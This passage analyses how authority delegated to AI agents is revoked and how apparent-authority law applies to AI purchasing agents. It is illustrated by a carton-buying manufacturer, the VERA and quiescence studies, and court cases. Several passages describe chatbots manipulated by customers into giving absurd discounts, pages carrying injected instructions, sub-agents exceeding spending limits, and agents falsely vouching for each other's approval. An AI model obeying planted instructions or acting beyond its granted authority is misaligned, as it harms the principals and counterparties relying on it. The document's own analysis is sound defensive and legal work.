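It is harder to decide who should lose authority when an agent has several grantors. Suppose the manufacturer also has a payment sub-agent, with grants from both the purchasing agent and a finance agent. The payment sub-agent has passed some of its authority to a foreign-payments sub-agent. There are now two chains:

- firm → purchasing agent → payment sub-agent → foreign-payments sub-agent
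- firm → finance agent → payment sub-agent → foreign-payments sub-agent

If the purchasing agent withdraws its grant, revoking everything below that grant would remove both payment agents. The finance agent could then no longer use them, even though it hadn't withdrawn anything.

Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, propose a more precise rule. The withdrawal should remove only agents with no other chain of valid grants from a root, which is a source of authority that everyone involved recognises. In this example, the firm is the root. For a grant *e* in a delegation graph G, the rule is:

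agents removed = reach(G) − reach(G without *e*)

Here, reach(G) is the set of agents that a valid chain connects to a root, and the minus sign removes the second set from the first. The set contains the purchasing, finance, payment and foreign-payments agents both before and after the withdrawal, because the payment sub-agent still has its grant from finance. The difference is empty, so no agent loses the authority to pay.

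An agent loses its authority exactly when every chain from a root to that agent includes the withdrawn grant. A program can find these agents by searching the graph from the roots twice, once with the grant and once without it, and picking out the agents reached only in the first search.

Liu and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. Over-revocation takes authority from agents that should have kept it, as the full cascade does to the two payment agents. Under-revocation leaves authority with agents that should have lost it. Suppose the packaging sub-agent has let a freight company's agent book deliveries for the manufacturer. If the purchasing agent then withdraws the packaging sub-agent's grant, a cascade within the manufacturer's systems would miss the freight company's agent. This limit is realistic because revocation usually operates within one organisation. In OAuth, for example,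 the server that issued a token revokes it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds more broadly that when an organisation's agents share an environment with those of others, it can no longer reach every agent on its own.

Under VERA's rule, either grant is enough by itself. But a firm that separates duties may require both purchasing and finance to authorise a payment. Losing either grant should then stop the payment sub-agent, but the rule would leave it active. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that such policies need a different formula. The graph also has to represent one permission at a time. If finance authorised the sub-agent only to pay wages, that grant shouldn't preserve its right to pay suppliers.

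The rule also treats timing differently from Griffiths and Wade's. Suppose the payment sub-agent received authority from purchasing on December 1, passed some on to the foreign-payments sub-agent on December 2, and received authority from finance on December 3. If purchasing withdrew its grant on December 4, Griffiths and Wade's rule would remove the foreign-payments sub-agent, because on December 2 the payment sub-agent had only purchasing's authority to give. VERA would keep it, because a valid chain through finance now exists. This avoids an interruption, but finance may not know that its grant now supports a second agent.

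### Two withdrawals at once

Suppose an incident leads the firm to withdraw both grants to the payment sub-agent at the same time. If two parts of the system each calculate the effect of one withdrawal on the original graph, neither calculation shows any agent losing authority, because the first still includes the chain through finance and the second still includes the chain through purchasing. Combining the two empty results gives another empty set, so both payment agents remain active with no valid authority.

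The system instead has to remove both grants from the graph before it calculates who can still be reached:

agents removed = reach(G) − reach(G without both grants)

Both payment agents now lose their authority, which is correct. Handling the withdrawals in order would also work if the system deleted the first grant before calculating the effect of the second.

To estimate how often this matters, Liu and colleagues generated 200 random graphs of 80 agents each and sampled 39,991 sets of two to four grants to the same agent. Calculating the effect of each grant separately missed at least one agent in an average of about 21% of cases across the graphs. The mean number missed was 0.24, and the maximum was five. Random graphs don't show how often this would happen in a firm. It is most likely in an emergency, when an administrator withdraws many grants at once and a missed agent could do the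 most damage.

### The replayed workflows

Liu and colleagues also tested the rule on workflows built with LangGraph, a popular framework for AI agents. They ran 25 combinations of workflow and input 20 times each, for a total of 500 traces with 2,000 delegations. They then replayed the traces and compared ways of handling 1,960 withdrawals:

| Method | Exactly right | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
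| VERA's rule | 100% | None in this test |
| Recheck every agent against the complete graph | 100% | Whoever checks needs the whole graph |
| Cascade to everything below | 35.7% | Removed the shared agent in all 320 cases where it had another valid grant |
| Cascade within one deployer's systems | 49.0% | Missed agents in all 880 cases that crossed to another deployer |

When each of the 25 combinations counted equally, the full cascade over-revoked for 46.9% of grants, with a 95% confidence interval of 29.3% to 64.8%. The cascade within one deployer under-revoked for 61.6%.

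VERA's perfect score shows that the software applied its formula correctly, but not that the formula suits every firm, because the test used that same formula to define the right answer. The 20 repetitions show that the software gives stable results, but they don't add new types of workflow, so the evidence about how agents share authority comes from 25 cases run under controlled conditions.

Liu and colleagues found some evidence that shared agents also occur in other people's software. They extracted 47 graphs from the code of 28 independent LangGraph applications, and 31 of the graphs had a component with more than one parent. The rule doesn't handle loops directly, so they could apply it to only 18 of the graphs. In those, a full cascade gave the wrong answer for 54.9% of the links. The graphs show how control can pass between parts of a program, but passing control may not always mean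 granting authority.

Someone could make an active agent look cut off by leaving one of its grants out of the evidence. To prevent this, VERA has each agent's deployer sign a complete list of the grants that agent has accepted. In the replay, VERA rejected all 260 attempts to omit grants and all 500 revocations signed by someone without the right to withdraw the grant. It can't protect against a deployer that signs false lists.

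### Sub-agents that outlive their parent

A sub-agent can keep working when the firm no longer trusts the agent above it. *Agent-ZTA* (Khan and Syed, 2026) describes a chain in which an attacker gains control of the first agent after it has delegated a task. The agents further down still have valid credentials and limits, so a tool that checks only the agent making a request would accept the request.

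The proposed remedy separates the authority an agent was granted from the authority it can use at the moment. The usable authority can shrink when something goes wrong elsewhere in the chain, but it can never exceed the grant. If the purchasing agent showed signs of an attack, the system might let the packaging sub-agent read catalogues but not place orders. It could also move sensitive operations into a restricted environment. The original grant would stay in place, so the firm could restore normal operation after an investigation.

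A problem with a sub-agent can also affect the work of the agent above it. If the packaging sub-agent reads a web page with malicious instructions, the system can re-evaluate the part of the purchasing agent's work that depends on that sub-agent, while unrelated work can continue. By default, the system refuses a request when security information is missing or out of date.

This resembles suspending an employee during an investigation, an option UNOPS and the United Nations have in addition to revocation. It depends on accurate alerts, which other systems must provide. Khan and Syed support the design with worked examples, so its usefulness in a running system is still unclear.

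### Work that continues after revocation

Revoking authority from exactly the right agents doesn't stop everything they have already started. Suppose the packaging sub-agent has queued a carton order for Monday morning, reserved a delivery truck, and used its credential to obtain a second one for a supplier's website. On Friday evening the firm cancels the task, revokes the sub-agent's token, and shuts down its program. The queue could still send the order on Monday, the freight company could still charge for the truck, and the second credential might still work.

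Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why common signs that an agent has stopped don't rule this out:

| Sign | What it establishes | What could still happen |
|---|---|---|
| A system acknowledges a cancellation | It has accepted or attempted the request | A sub-agent finishes its part of the task |
| The agent's program exits | One program has stopped | A scheduled job places an order next week |
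| A server revokes a token | The server no longer accepts that token | A credential obtained with the token still works |
| The firm applies VERA's rule | The right agents have lost their authority | An order already in a queue goes through |
| One system reports no open work | That system has nothing outstanding | A message from another system arrives a moment later |

Cancelling an agent's task is often only a request to stop it. In MCP and A2A, two widely used protocols for connecting agents, a successful response to a cancellation request doesn't guarantee that all the work has stopped. Zhu and Wang also cite tests of agent frameworks in which tasks kept running after a cancellation or timeout, or ran again.

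### Root-scoped quiescence

Zhu and Wang propose a certificate that one source of authority can no longer produce new effects. They call this state root-scoped quiescence. It applies to a single root, so work under other roots can continue. If purchasing and finance count as separate roots, the manufacturer could shut down everything that relies on purchasing without stopping finance's payments. The procedure has six steps:

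1. A central record retires purchasing's current authority. From then on, nobody can issue or widen a grant under it.
2. The system finds everything that still relies on that authority, including tasks, credentials, queued messages, scheduled jobs and reservations.
3. Each system that can produce an effect, such as the ordering system or the freight company's booking system, installs a fence. The fence refuses any new action under the retired authority.
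4. The systems account for every message between them. Each message has its own number and must end in one recorded outcome: acceptance, refusal or expiry.
5. Each system signs a report of what it has closed and what it accepted before its fence was in place.
6. A verifier combines the reports and decides whether any authority remains in use.

The first step doesn't block actions already on their way. A carton order could reach the ordering system after the firm retires purchasing's authority but before the fence is ready. The ordering system may accept the order, but it must record it and confirm that it can't lead to new commitments. The certificate doesn't undo such orders, so the firm still has to decide whether to cancel them with the supplier.

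The message numbers let the verifier detect messages that are still in transit. Suppose the ordering system sends the freight system a message and then reports that it has no open work. The freight system checks its own records before the message arrives and also reports no open work. Both reports are true, but the freight system could still book a truck when it receives the message. The verifier can detect the message only by comparing what each system sent with what the others received.

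Suppose purchasing's authority is retired while a payment sub-agent it shares with finance has a payment waiting under that authority. The sub-agent can continue under its separate grant from finance, but the system must first authorise the waiting payment again under finance's current authority. Otherwise, purchasing's retired authority would still take effect through the shared agent. If a payment needs approval from both purchasing and finance, it can't continue without purchasing. Zhu and Wang's procedure covers payments that need both grants as well as those that need only one, while VERA covers only the latter.

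The verifier returns one of three results. "Quiescent" means that the retired authority can no longer produce new effects in the systems covered. "Not quiescent" means that the verifier has found a way it still could, and "indeterminate" means that evidence is missing or inconsistent. A timeout never changes "not quiescent" or "indeterminate" to "quiescent".

### Tests and limits of quiescence

Zhu and Wang tested the procedure in 17 cases. The controller tried to stop an action that a separate program had already scheduled. The action went through in both cases that used cancellation alone, even though the program had acknowledged the cancellation. Retiring the authority without installing a fence also failed in the one case tested. With a fence, the system refused the action in both standard cases, after a restart, and when a second process used an old copy of the records.

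The action was the same each time, so the fence accounts for the difference. All 17 cases ended as Zhu and Wang had specified beforehand, and a separately written checker confirmed these results. The checker also rejected 44 records that they had altered and given new digital fingerprints to match.

These tests ran the mechanism on one local system, with case labels representing different services, and didn't involve a real bank, supplier or cloud provider. Zhu and Wang also prove that the verifier never wrongly reports quiescence under their assumptions. They assume that the firm has a complete list of systems through which the authority could act, and that every relevant action passes through one that can refuse it. A stray company card that works on a supplier's website would violate the second assumption.

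Some outside systems can't meet these requirements. A supplier's website, for example, may have no way to list pending orders, refuse late ones or prove that they have expired. From outside, a website with no pending orders could look the same as one that will place an order tomorrow. No verifier can always tell the two apart, so the correct answer is "indeterminate". The manufacturer might never get a certificate for work involving that supplier.

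### Speed and completeness compared with human practice

Organisations can withdraw one person's authority quickly, but they take much longer to find authority that should already have ended. The University of Minnesota relies on annual reviews and monthly exception reports. Emory's checklist gives its units roughly four months, from September to January, to replace their old letters. In VERA's tests on generated graphs with 2,000 agents, the calculation took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the signed evidence took just under half a second.

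That time doesn't include getting the news to every system. Liu and colleagues suggest a way to estimate how much an agent can do before it arrives:

late actions = actions per minute × (minutes a system relies on its saved copy + minutes for the news to arrive)

If the packaging sub-agent can place one order a minute, the withdrawal takes two minutes to arrive, and the ordering system relies on a saved permission for up to ten minutes, the sub-agent could place 12 more orders, totaling $48,000 at $4,000 each. But its budget is $6,000, so a working ledger would block most of them. Spending limits therefore also limit the cost of slow revocation. Short-lived credentials help too, because they stop working unless someone renews them.

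The calculation is usually simpler for staff because authority mostly follows reporting lines, so each person normally has one grantor. When someone has authority from two sources, a colleague can ask which one applies, but the payment sub-agent needs a rule for this in advance.

People can also stop unfinished work that isn't recorded in any register. A buyer who hears that their authority has ended can abandon the order they planned to place on Monday and tell the new manager about a truck they have reserved. But a departing employee may forget these things or refuse to cooperate. Zhu and Wang's certificate would provide stronger evidence, but only for systems on the firm's list.

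When the operations manager leaves, the manufacturer should therefore block new orders at the ordering system before it decides which grants to keep. It can then look for queued orders, reservations and extra credentials, and lift the block for each sub-agent as the new manager confirms its grant. If the factory can't wait for cartons, a person with authority can order them.

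## Apparent authority

Suppose someone types the purchasing agent's monthly limit into the wrong field, so that the ordering system accepts single orders of up to $20,000. The packaging sub-agent then orders $18,000 worth of cartons printed with the manufacturer's logo, far above the $5,000 limit per purchase and without approval from anyone at the firm. By the time the operations manager notices, the supplier has spent $13,000 making cartons that it can't sell to anyone else.

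The sub-agent had permission to place the order but no authority. The supplier has never seen the firm's authority matrix and may have had good reason to think the order was genuine. The law protects such outsiders through apparent authority, which can bind a principal to a contract it never authorised. Barnes (2021) traces the doctrine to the 19th century and quotes the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes, who wrote in 1891 that a principal who employs an agent leads the public to believe the agent has certain powers. The firm can tell suppliers about the limits on its agents' authority, which they can rarely check for themselves. Without the doctrine, a careful supplier would need to see a board resolution before printing the cartons.

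### The three elements

Sections 2.03 and 3.03 of the American Law Institute's Restatement require three things:

- Manifestation: the principal indicates, by words or conduct, that someone has authority to act for it.
- Reasonable belief: the counterparty believes this, and the belief is reasonable.
- Causal link: the belief is traceable to what the principal said or did.

In the carton case, the manufacturer made a manifestation when it opened an account with the supplier and told the supplier to expect orders from the ordering system. The supplier's belief is reasonable if a factory of this size might well buy $18,000 worth of cartons at once. The link exists if the supplier accepted the order because it came from that system, but not if its sales staff accepted every order without checking who sent it.

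Apparent authority depends on what the counterparty reasonably believed, whereas actual authority depends on what the agent reasonably believed. Apparent authority is easier to apply to software agents, because nobody has to decide what a program believed.

Some courts also require the counterparty to have lost something. The Ninth Circuit's model jury instruction *Apparent Agency* requires the counterparty to have relied to its detriment, which the Restatement's definition doesn't. A supplier that has printed the cartons passes both tests, but one that has only acknowledged the order might fail the Ninth Circuit's.

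Two related rules cover cases without a manifestation. Under section 2.05, a firm may be liable if it carelessly caused a supplier to believe in an agent's authority, or knew of the belief and took no reasonable steps to correct it. The supplier must have changed its position as a result. This could apply if the manager did nothing after learning that an old sub-agent was still emailing suppliers. Section 2.06 covers agents that don't reveal that they are acting for anyone. The firm can't rely on private instructions that give such an agent less authority than an outsider would have expected if the firm had been named.

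### Authority that comes with a post

A firm often makes its manifestation simply by giving someone a job. English lawyers usually call apparent authority "ostensible authority". In *Armagas Ltd v Mundogas SA (‘The Ocean Frost’)*, heard by the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, Lord Keith explained that it generally arises when a principal puts an agent in a position that outsiders regard as carrying authority for the kind of transaction in question. A firm that appoints a director of procurement therefore signals to suppliers that this person has the powers they would expect with that title, even if the firm's private matrix sets a lower limit.

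The firm need not even make a formal appointment. In *Freeman and Lockyer v Buckhurst Park Properties* (1964), a company's board let one director act as managing director, although it had never appointed him to the post. He hired a firm of architects, and the company later refused to pay them. The Court of Appeal held that the contract bound the company, because the board had known how he was acting and had let him continue. Lord Justice Diplock set out four conditions for enforcing such a contract:

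1. Someone represented to the outsider that the agent had authority to make this kind of contract for the company.
2. Whoever made the representation had actual authority to manage the company's business, either generally or in the matters the contract concerned.
3. The representation led the outsider to make the contract.
4. The company's constitution allowed it to make such a contract and to delegate the power to the agent.

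Later legislation has made the fourth condition much less important. The second still matters a great deal in a chain of agents, because it concerns who vouched for an agent's authority.

AI agents don't yet hold positions with a generally understood scope. A supplier can guess roughly what a director of procurement may sign, but trade custom offers little guidance on what a "packaging sub-agent" may spend, so the supplier has to rely on other signs. The law firm FBT Gibbons lists several, including an authenticated session, a payment authorization, past purchases and a platform's assurance that the agent is entitled to act. Each establishes something different, and none proves that the principal wanted a particular purchase. Until customs develop, the name a company gives its agent may also affect how much authority the agent appears to have, since "carton reorder bot" suggests less than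 "head of purchasing".

### An agent cannot vouch for itself

The principal's own words or conduct must create the appearance of authority. Under the Ninth Circuit's instruction, apparent agency can never arise solely from the acts of the supposed agent, and Lord Keith stated the same rule in *Armagas*. Without this rule, anyone could put a firm in debt by claiming to represent it.

Stern and Greenwood's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* illustrates apparent authority with a bar manager who tells a distributor that she is authorized to sign agreements for new products. Her statement alone wouldn't give her apparent authority, but the bar's decision to make her its manager might.

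Electronic forms can hide the same mistake. New Jersey Courts' *Justin Gayles et al. vs. Sky Zone* concerns a trampoline park where adults who brought children had to sign a waiver at a computer, certifying that they were the child's parent or guardian or had a power of attorney. One adult signed for someone else's child, who then broke a leg. The park argued that the adult had apparent authority to accept the waiver's arbitration clause for the parent. The appeal court ruled that the evidence so far didn't entitle the park to rely on apparent authority as a matter of law.

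An AI agent that ticks a box marked "I am authorised to buy for this company", or writes "my limit is $20,000" in an email, is in much the same position as that adult. The result could be different if the operations manager had opened an account with the supplier and agreed that every order placed through it would bind the firm, because that promise would have come from a person with authority.

A digital token signed by the firm's own server also comes from the firm, even when the agent delivers it. If a typing error causes the server to issue a token for orders up to $20,000, the supplier may still rely on it as the firm's manifestation of the agent's authority.

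### When the supplier should ask questions

A supplier has no general duty to investigate every buyer. But it loses the protection of apparent authority if it asks no questions when the circumstances would make a reasonable supplier doubt the agent's authority. Warning signs might include an order six times the usual size, a new delivery address, or terms that make no sense for the buyer.

Someone who exploits an agent's weaknesses should also be unable to claim a reasonable belief in its authority. Helms, Krieser and Wolf (2024), in *Can Chatbot Interactions Lead To Enforceable Contracts?*, describe a customer who told a car dealer's chatbot to agree with everything he said and then "bought" a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1. They see almost no chance that a court would enforce such a deal. The answer could well have been different if the customer had offered the full price and the dealer had presented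 the chatbot as a way to buy cars.

In *The Bot Gave Away the Store*, Hinojosa discusses a similar story about a small British business, posted on Reddit in February 2026. A customer reportedly spent an hour persuading the firm's chatbot to offer a discount and then raise it to 80%. He placed an order worth thousands of pounds, which the owner cancelled, refunding his deposit. Hinojosa argues that apparent authority should generally make businesses honour their chatbots' promises, because businesses choose, configure and monitor the chatbots. She accepts that this customer's conduct makes his case simpler. A carton supplier that hid an instruction to "order 20,000" on its web page would have an even weaker claim.

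It is less clear what a reasonable supplier would notice when software accepts its orders. A salesperson who usually receives $3,000 orders from the manufacturer might telephone about one for $18,000. An automated system would confirm it immediately unless someone had programmed a check. A court could reasonably ask whether a careful supplier would have set up such a check. Otherwise, suppliers could avoid having doubts about whether an order was authorized by replacing their salespeople with software.

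### Authority that lingers

Revoking an agent's actual authority doesn't immediately end its apparent authority. Under section 3.11 of the Restatement, apparent authority lasts until the counterparty can no longer reasonably believe that the agent still has actual authority. A supplier that has dealt with a firm's buyer for a year may normally assume that the buyer still has the job. To end the buyer's apparent authority, the firm therefore has to tell the supplier about the change, unless the supplier learns of it some other way.

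Suppose the manufacturer revokes the packaging sub-agent's authority on Friday, but an order the sub-agent had already queued on the supplier's website goes through on Monday. If the supplier has heard nothing of the revocation, the order probably binds the manufacturer. Notifying the sub-agent or updating the manufacturer's own register would not change the supplier's position.

Blocking orders in the firm's own ordering system won't stop sub-agents from placing them elsewhere, so the firm also needs a list of every supplier each sub-agent has dealt with in order to notify them. A human buyer who leaves can usually name their regular suppliers. An AI agent may have contacted hundreds in a week, but it may also have left a complete log, which makes the notices easier to send. If a credential shows its expiry date, suppliers have advance notice and can't reasonably rely on it after that date.

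### When one agent vouches for another

Suppose the carton supplier knows that the packaging sub-agent may spend only $5,000. The supplier asks the purchasing agent about the $18,000 order, and the purchasing agent replies that the subsidiary's chief executive has approved it. In fact, the chief executive has not approved it. Can the supplier rely on the reply? Two English cases suggest different answers.

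In *Armagas Ltd. v. Mundogas S.A. (The Ocean Frost)*, Armagas bought a ship from Mundogas and chartered it back to the seller. Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's summary of the Court of Appeal's 1984 decision describes how Mundogas's chartering manager signed a three-year charter without authority. Armagas knew that such a deal was beyond his usual powers but believed that senior management had approved it. Mundogas refused to honour the charter, and both the Court of Appeal and the House of Lords ruled in its favour. The manager's position didn't give him apparent authority to report that his superiors had agreed, so Armagas couldn't rely on his word that they had.

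The second case, *First Energy v Hungarian International Bank*, came a few years later. A customer knew that a bank's regional manager couldn't approve a loan facility himself. The manager wrote, falsely, that head office had approved it. According to a 1993 law report in The Independent, the customer argued that the manager had apparent authority to communicate head office's approval, even though he couldn't give it. The Court of Appeal agreed. Lord Justice Steyn thought that the bank's broad reading of *Armagas* would defeat the reasonable expectations of honest people.

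The cases are compatible if apparent authority depends on what the firm did to make the agent a channel for its decisions. A bank that employs a senior manager to deal with borrowers expects them to learn its decisions from him. In the carton example, the supplier would have a good argument if the manufacturer had told suppliers to send all questions about approval to the purchasing agent, or if earlier approvals had always come through that agent and had been genuine. If the purchasing agent simply answered a message, *Armagas* is the closer case.

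A longer chain doesn't improve the supplier's position. The packaging sub-agent might refer the supplier to the purchasing agent, which refers it to a finance agent, and all three might confirm the order. Under Diplock's second condition, a confirmation counts only if it comes from someone with actual authority over the matter. An agent with a $5,000 limit could vouch for another agent only up to $5,000. The agents may also all repeat the same false statement without checking it, so the supplier should ask the chief executive through contact details it already has.

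### Dealing with the US government

Suppliers to the US government get much less protection. The leading case is *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill* (1947). Farmers in Idaho asked a local committee, which acted for a government insurer, whether they could insure spring wheat sown on land where winter wheat had failed. The committee said yes, although the insurer's regulations excluded reseeded wheat. A drought then destroyed most of the crop, and the Supreme Court decided 5–4 that the insurer didn't have to pay. Anyone who deals with the government takes the risk that an official's promise exceeds the official's authority, even if the official doesn't know the limits either.

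The court treated publication of the regulations in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, as notice to everyone. In dissent, Justice Jackson thought it absurd to assume that farmers knew what the *Register* contained. The majority reasoned that only Congress can decide how public money may be spent, and that an official's mistake shouldn't expand what Congress allowed.

The rule doesn't apply to all public bodies. In the 2004 English case *Racing UK Ltd v Doncaster Racecourse Ltd*, as summarised by Maitland Chambers, a racecourse company's chief executive signed an agreement without actual authority to bind the local council. The council had represented by its conduct that he had authority, so the court applied *Freeman and Lockyer* and held the council to the agreement.

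If the buyer in the $18,000 carton order were a US federal agency, the supplier would have to check what the AI agent was authorized to order. Past payments and an official email address wouldn't bind the agency unless the agent had actual authority or the agency later ratified the order. A private firm has reason to publish its agents' limits, because suppliers that don't know about them may be able to enforce orders that exceed them. In federal contracting, the supplier has more reason than the agency to make sure the limits are known before it accepts an order.

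### Whether software can be an agent

All of these cases involved human agents. The Restatement limits the role of agent to persons, meaning individuals, organisations and other entities that can hold rights and owe duties, so a program doesn't qualify. Kleinberger (2011), in a textbook on agency, likewise states that a machine or program can't be an agent, even if it serves as an intermediary.

The Restatement treats programs as "instrumentalities" of the people who use them. Helms and colleagues retell its illustration of a man who trains his dog to fetch beer from a shop, where the shopkeeper loads the dog's pack and bills the owner. When the dog begins making trips on its own, the owner refuses to pay. He still owes the money, because earlier dealings established the arrangement and the shopkeeper had no notice that these trips were different. The same reasoning could make the manufacturer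 pay for the sub-agent's cartons, even though neither the dog nor the program is legally an agent.

Helms and colleagues compare the question to apparent authority, since both depend on whether the outsider could reasonably think the principal had approved the dealing. The two routes may still lead to different results in marginal cases. If the sub-agent is only a tool, its order is like one where an employee typed an extra zero. A court might then apply the rules on mistake in contracts and ask whether the supplier knew, or should have known, that the order was an error. For an $18,000 order that looks normal, either route probably favours the supplier.

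Powell, in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents*, points out that the Restatement rules out programs as agents but describes only the programs available "at present" as instrumentalities. Powell argues that its drafters had simple automated programs in mind, and that agency law should recognise systems that can handle unexpected events as persons. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, think by contrast that applying agency law directly to AI is a mistake. They instead use it as a list of harms for engineers to prevent, partly through the interfaces that control what software can do.

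A supplier that can't hold the firm to a human buyer's order can usually sue the buyer personally, because people who claim to act for a principal implicitly guarantee that they have the authority to do so. A program can't give that guarantee or pay damages. Apparent authority therefore matters more to suppliers that deal with AI agents, since they have one fewer person to sue if it fails. Making the sub-agent a legal person would do little for the carton supplier unless the sub-agent also had money.

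However, the company that provides an AI agent is a legal person. Stern and Greenwood suggest that a provider that operates a shopping agent might itself be the customer's legal agent, depending on their contract and how they work together. A June 2026 overview by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit describes a related theory in *Mobley v. Workday*. In that case, a federal court let job applicants pursue discrimination claims on the basis that Workday, which supplies screening software, acted as the employers' agent.

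### Electronic-agent statutes

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) of 1999, which nearly every US state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that acts or responds without review by an individual. Under section 14, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual knew of their actions or reviewed the terms. The manufacturer therefore can't escape the order just by showing that no employee saw it.

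The word "agent" in the statute doesn't make the program an agent in law, and the statute doesn't specify how much a program may spend. Under section 9, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act. The federal E-Sign Act similarly protects contracts made by electronic agents only if the agents' actions are "legally attributable" to the person concerned. Courts still have to decide whether an order beyond the manager's instructions was the firm's act, and they will probably use agency law or something close to it.

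Even if the order binds the firm, the two sides may disagree about its terms. The sub-agent might have accepted a clause that forbids returns or sends disputes to arbitration. Patel (2026), in *Contracting By Agent*, expects courts to apply their usual tests of notice and assent. Patel also thinks buyers could have a stronger procedural argument against unfair standard terms when an AI agent completed the checkout, because the buyers never had a realistic chance to read the terms. This argument may help consumers more than a manufacturer that chose to automate its purchasing.

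### What courts have decided about AI

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided by a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It told him he could claim the reduction within 90 days, but the airline's policy didn't allow claims after the trip. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the tribunal found Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and awarded Moffatt $650.88 in damages. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

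The tribunal in *Moffatt* based its decision on negligent misrepresentation, not apparent authority, though people often cite the case as proof that a chatbot's promises bind its owner. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, also calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. The legal ground affects how much a supplier can recover. If the $18,000 contract is binding, the manufacturer owes the full price. If the supplier can show only that the manufacturer was careless, a court would probably aim to compensate the supplier for the $13,000 it spent on the cartons, but not for its $5,000 profit.

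In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court in China reached the opposite result on a chatbot's promise. The chatbot had given a user an incorrect address for a university campus and promised him ¥100,000 if it was wrong. Liang's *Hangzhou AI hallucination case* reports that the court ruled the promise didn't bind the developer. Neither side appealed. According to Sixth Tone, the court found that the AI couldn't make a binding declaration of its own and that the developer hadn't authorised it to make one for the company.

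The facts may explain much of the difference. Air Canada had put its chatbot on its website to answer questions about its fares. The Chinese developer offered a general source of information, and nothing suggested that it had given the system power to promise compensation. A purchasing agent connected to a firm's ordering system is much more like the airline's chatbot.

In May 2026, a German appeal court also held a business responsible for what its chatbot said. The case, reported in CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), involved a medical practice whose chatbot had described two doctors as specialists in fields where they didn't hold that title. The court attributed the statements to the practice under unfair competition law and considered it irrelevant whether the practice had given the chatbot only correct data. The ruling wasn't final when CMS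 summarised it, and it concerned advertising, not whether a contract was binding.

In August 2026, a US federal appeals court considered Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose AI shopping assistant logged in to Amazon for its users. Amazon had sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, reports that the court called the assistant "a tool, not a person" and held that it was the users who accessed Amazon's computers. This fits the Restatement's view of programs as instruments. But the court limited its ruling to the meaning of "access" in that law and expressly declined to create a general legal regime for AI agents.

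The result also depended on the assistant's design. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, notes that the assistant worked through a browser on the user's computer, while many newer agents run on their provider's machines. Wu proposes asking instead whom the agent was acting for. That test would work well for the manufacturer's sub-agents, which buy cartons for the firm wherever their software runs. But it would not establish whether a sub-agent had authority to place an $18,000 order.

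### Who bears the loss on the $18,000 order

None of these rulings decided whether an AI buyer had apparent authority to exceed its limit. Under the general rules, with a private manufacturer as the buyer in every row except the last, the likely results are:

| Facts | Who probably bears the loss | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The order comes from the firm's ordering system, and the supplier knows of no limit | Manufacturer | The firm set up the channel, and the order looks normal |
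| The supplier signed terms that cap AI agents' orders at $5,000 | Supplier | It knew that the order exceeded the cap |
| The supplier signed those terms, but the firm has since paid for three orders of about $15,000 each | Probably the manufacturer | Its conduct suggested that it no longer applied the cap |
| The firm revoked the sub-agent's authority but didn't tell the supplier | Manufacturer | Apparent authority continued |
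| The firm revoked the authority and notified the supplier's order desk before the order | Supplier | It could no longer reasonably believe in the authority |
| The order comes from an unknown email address, with the sub-agent's own claim to a $20,000 limit | Supplier | Only the sub-agent vouched for its authority |
| The buyer is a US federal agency | Supplier | Apparent authority doesn't bind the government |

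The third row is the least certain. Paying for one order of $5,400 wouldn't suggest that the firm would accept one for $18,000, and the terms might state that past payments don't change the cap. But if the firm's accounting software automatically pays every invoice that matches an order, the supplier sees only that the firm keeps paying. Each payment could therefore widen the sub-agent's apparent authority, even if nobody at the firm has noticed the error.

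The loss may also be smaller than the price. A manufacturer that has to pay $18,000 still gets the cartons and may use them over the next year. A supplier that hasn't started printing has lost little even if it can't enforce the order.

If the sub-agent paid by card, the dispute may begin as a request to reverse the charge. FBT Gibbons warns that sellers' fraud checks look for stolen credentials and hijacked accounts, and may be poorly suited to a genuine agent that exceeded its instructions. The supplier could prove that the login was real and the goods were delivered, but that would not answer the firm's complaint that the agent exceeded its instructions. The payment company might reverse the charge before any court considered apparent authority.

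### Whether machine-readable limits count as notice

Given the table, a simple precaution is to tell suppliers about the limits. English law already recognises this for human agents. isurv's *Overbrooke Estates Ltd v Glencombe Properties Ltd* describes a 1974 case in which a property auction catalogue stated that the auctioneers had no authority to make representations about the property. The buyers later complained about something the auctioneers had told them by telephone. The court treated the catalogue's statement as a valid public limit on the auctioneers' authority, so the sellers could rely on it.

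A firm could attach its limits to every order in a form that the supplier's software can read. The Restatement's definition of notice covers this, because a person has notice of a fact if they know it, have reason to know it, or have received an effective notification of it. Under section 15 of UETA, a business can receive an electronic record even if no individual is aware of it, provided the record is in a form that the business's system can process. Receiving the record doesn't mean that the business has understood it, however.

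A $5,000 limit would be most effective in a credential that the supplier's system must check before it accepts an order. A supplier that skipped the check, or accepted an $18,000 order despite the limit, could hardly claim a reasonable belief that the agent had authority. The firm's case would be weaker if the limit were in an optional field that most suppliers' software ignores. The case should improve as more suppliers adopt the same standard, because a reasonable supplier would then be expected to read the field.

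A limit that the firm only publishes on its website would be even weaker. Publication in the *Federal Register* counts as notice to everyone, but a private firm has no equivalent power over its suppliers. Even official registers don't always have that effect. Under section 40 of the UK's Companies Act 2006, someone who deals with a company in good faith doesn't have to check whether its constitution limits the directors' powers, even though the constitution is on a public register.

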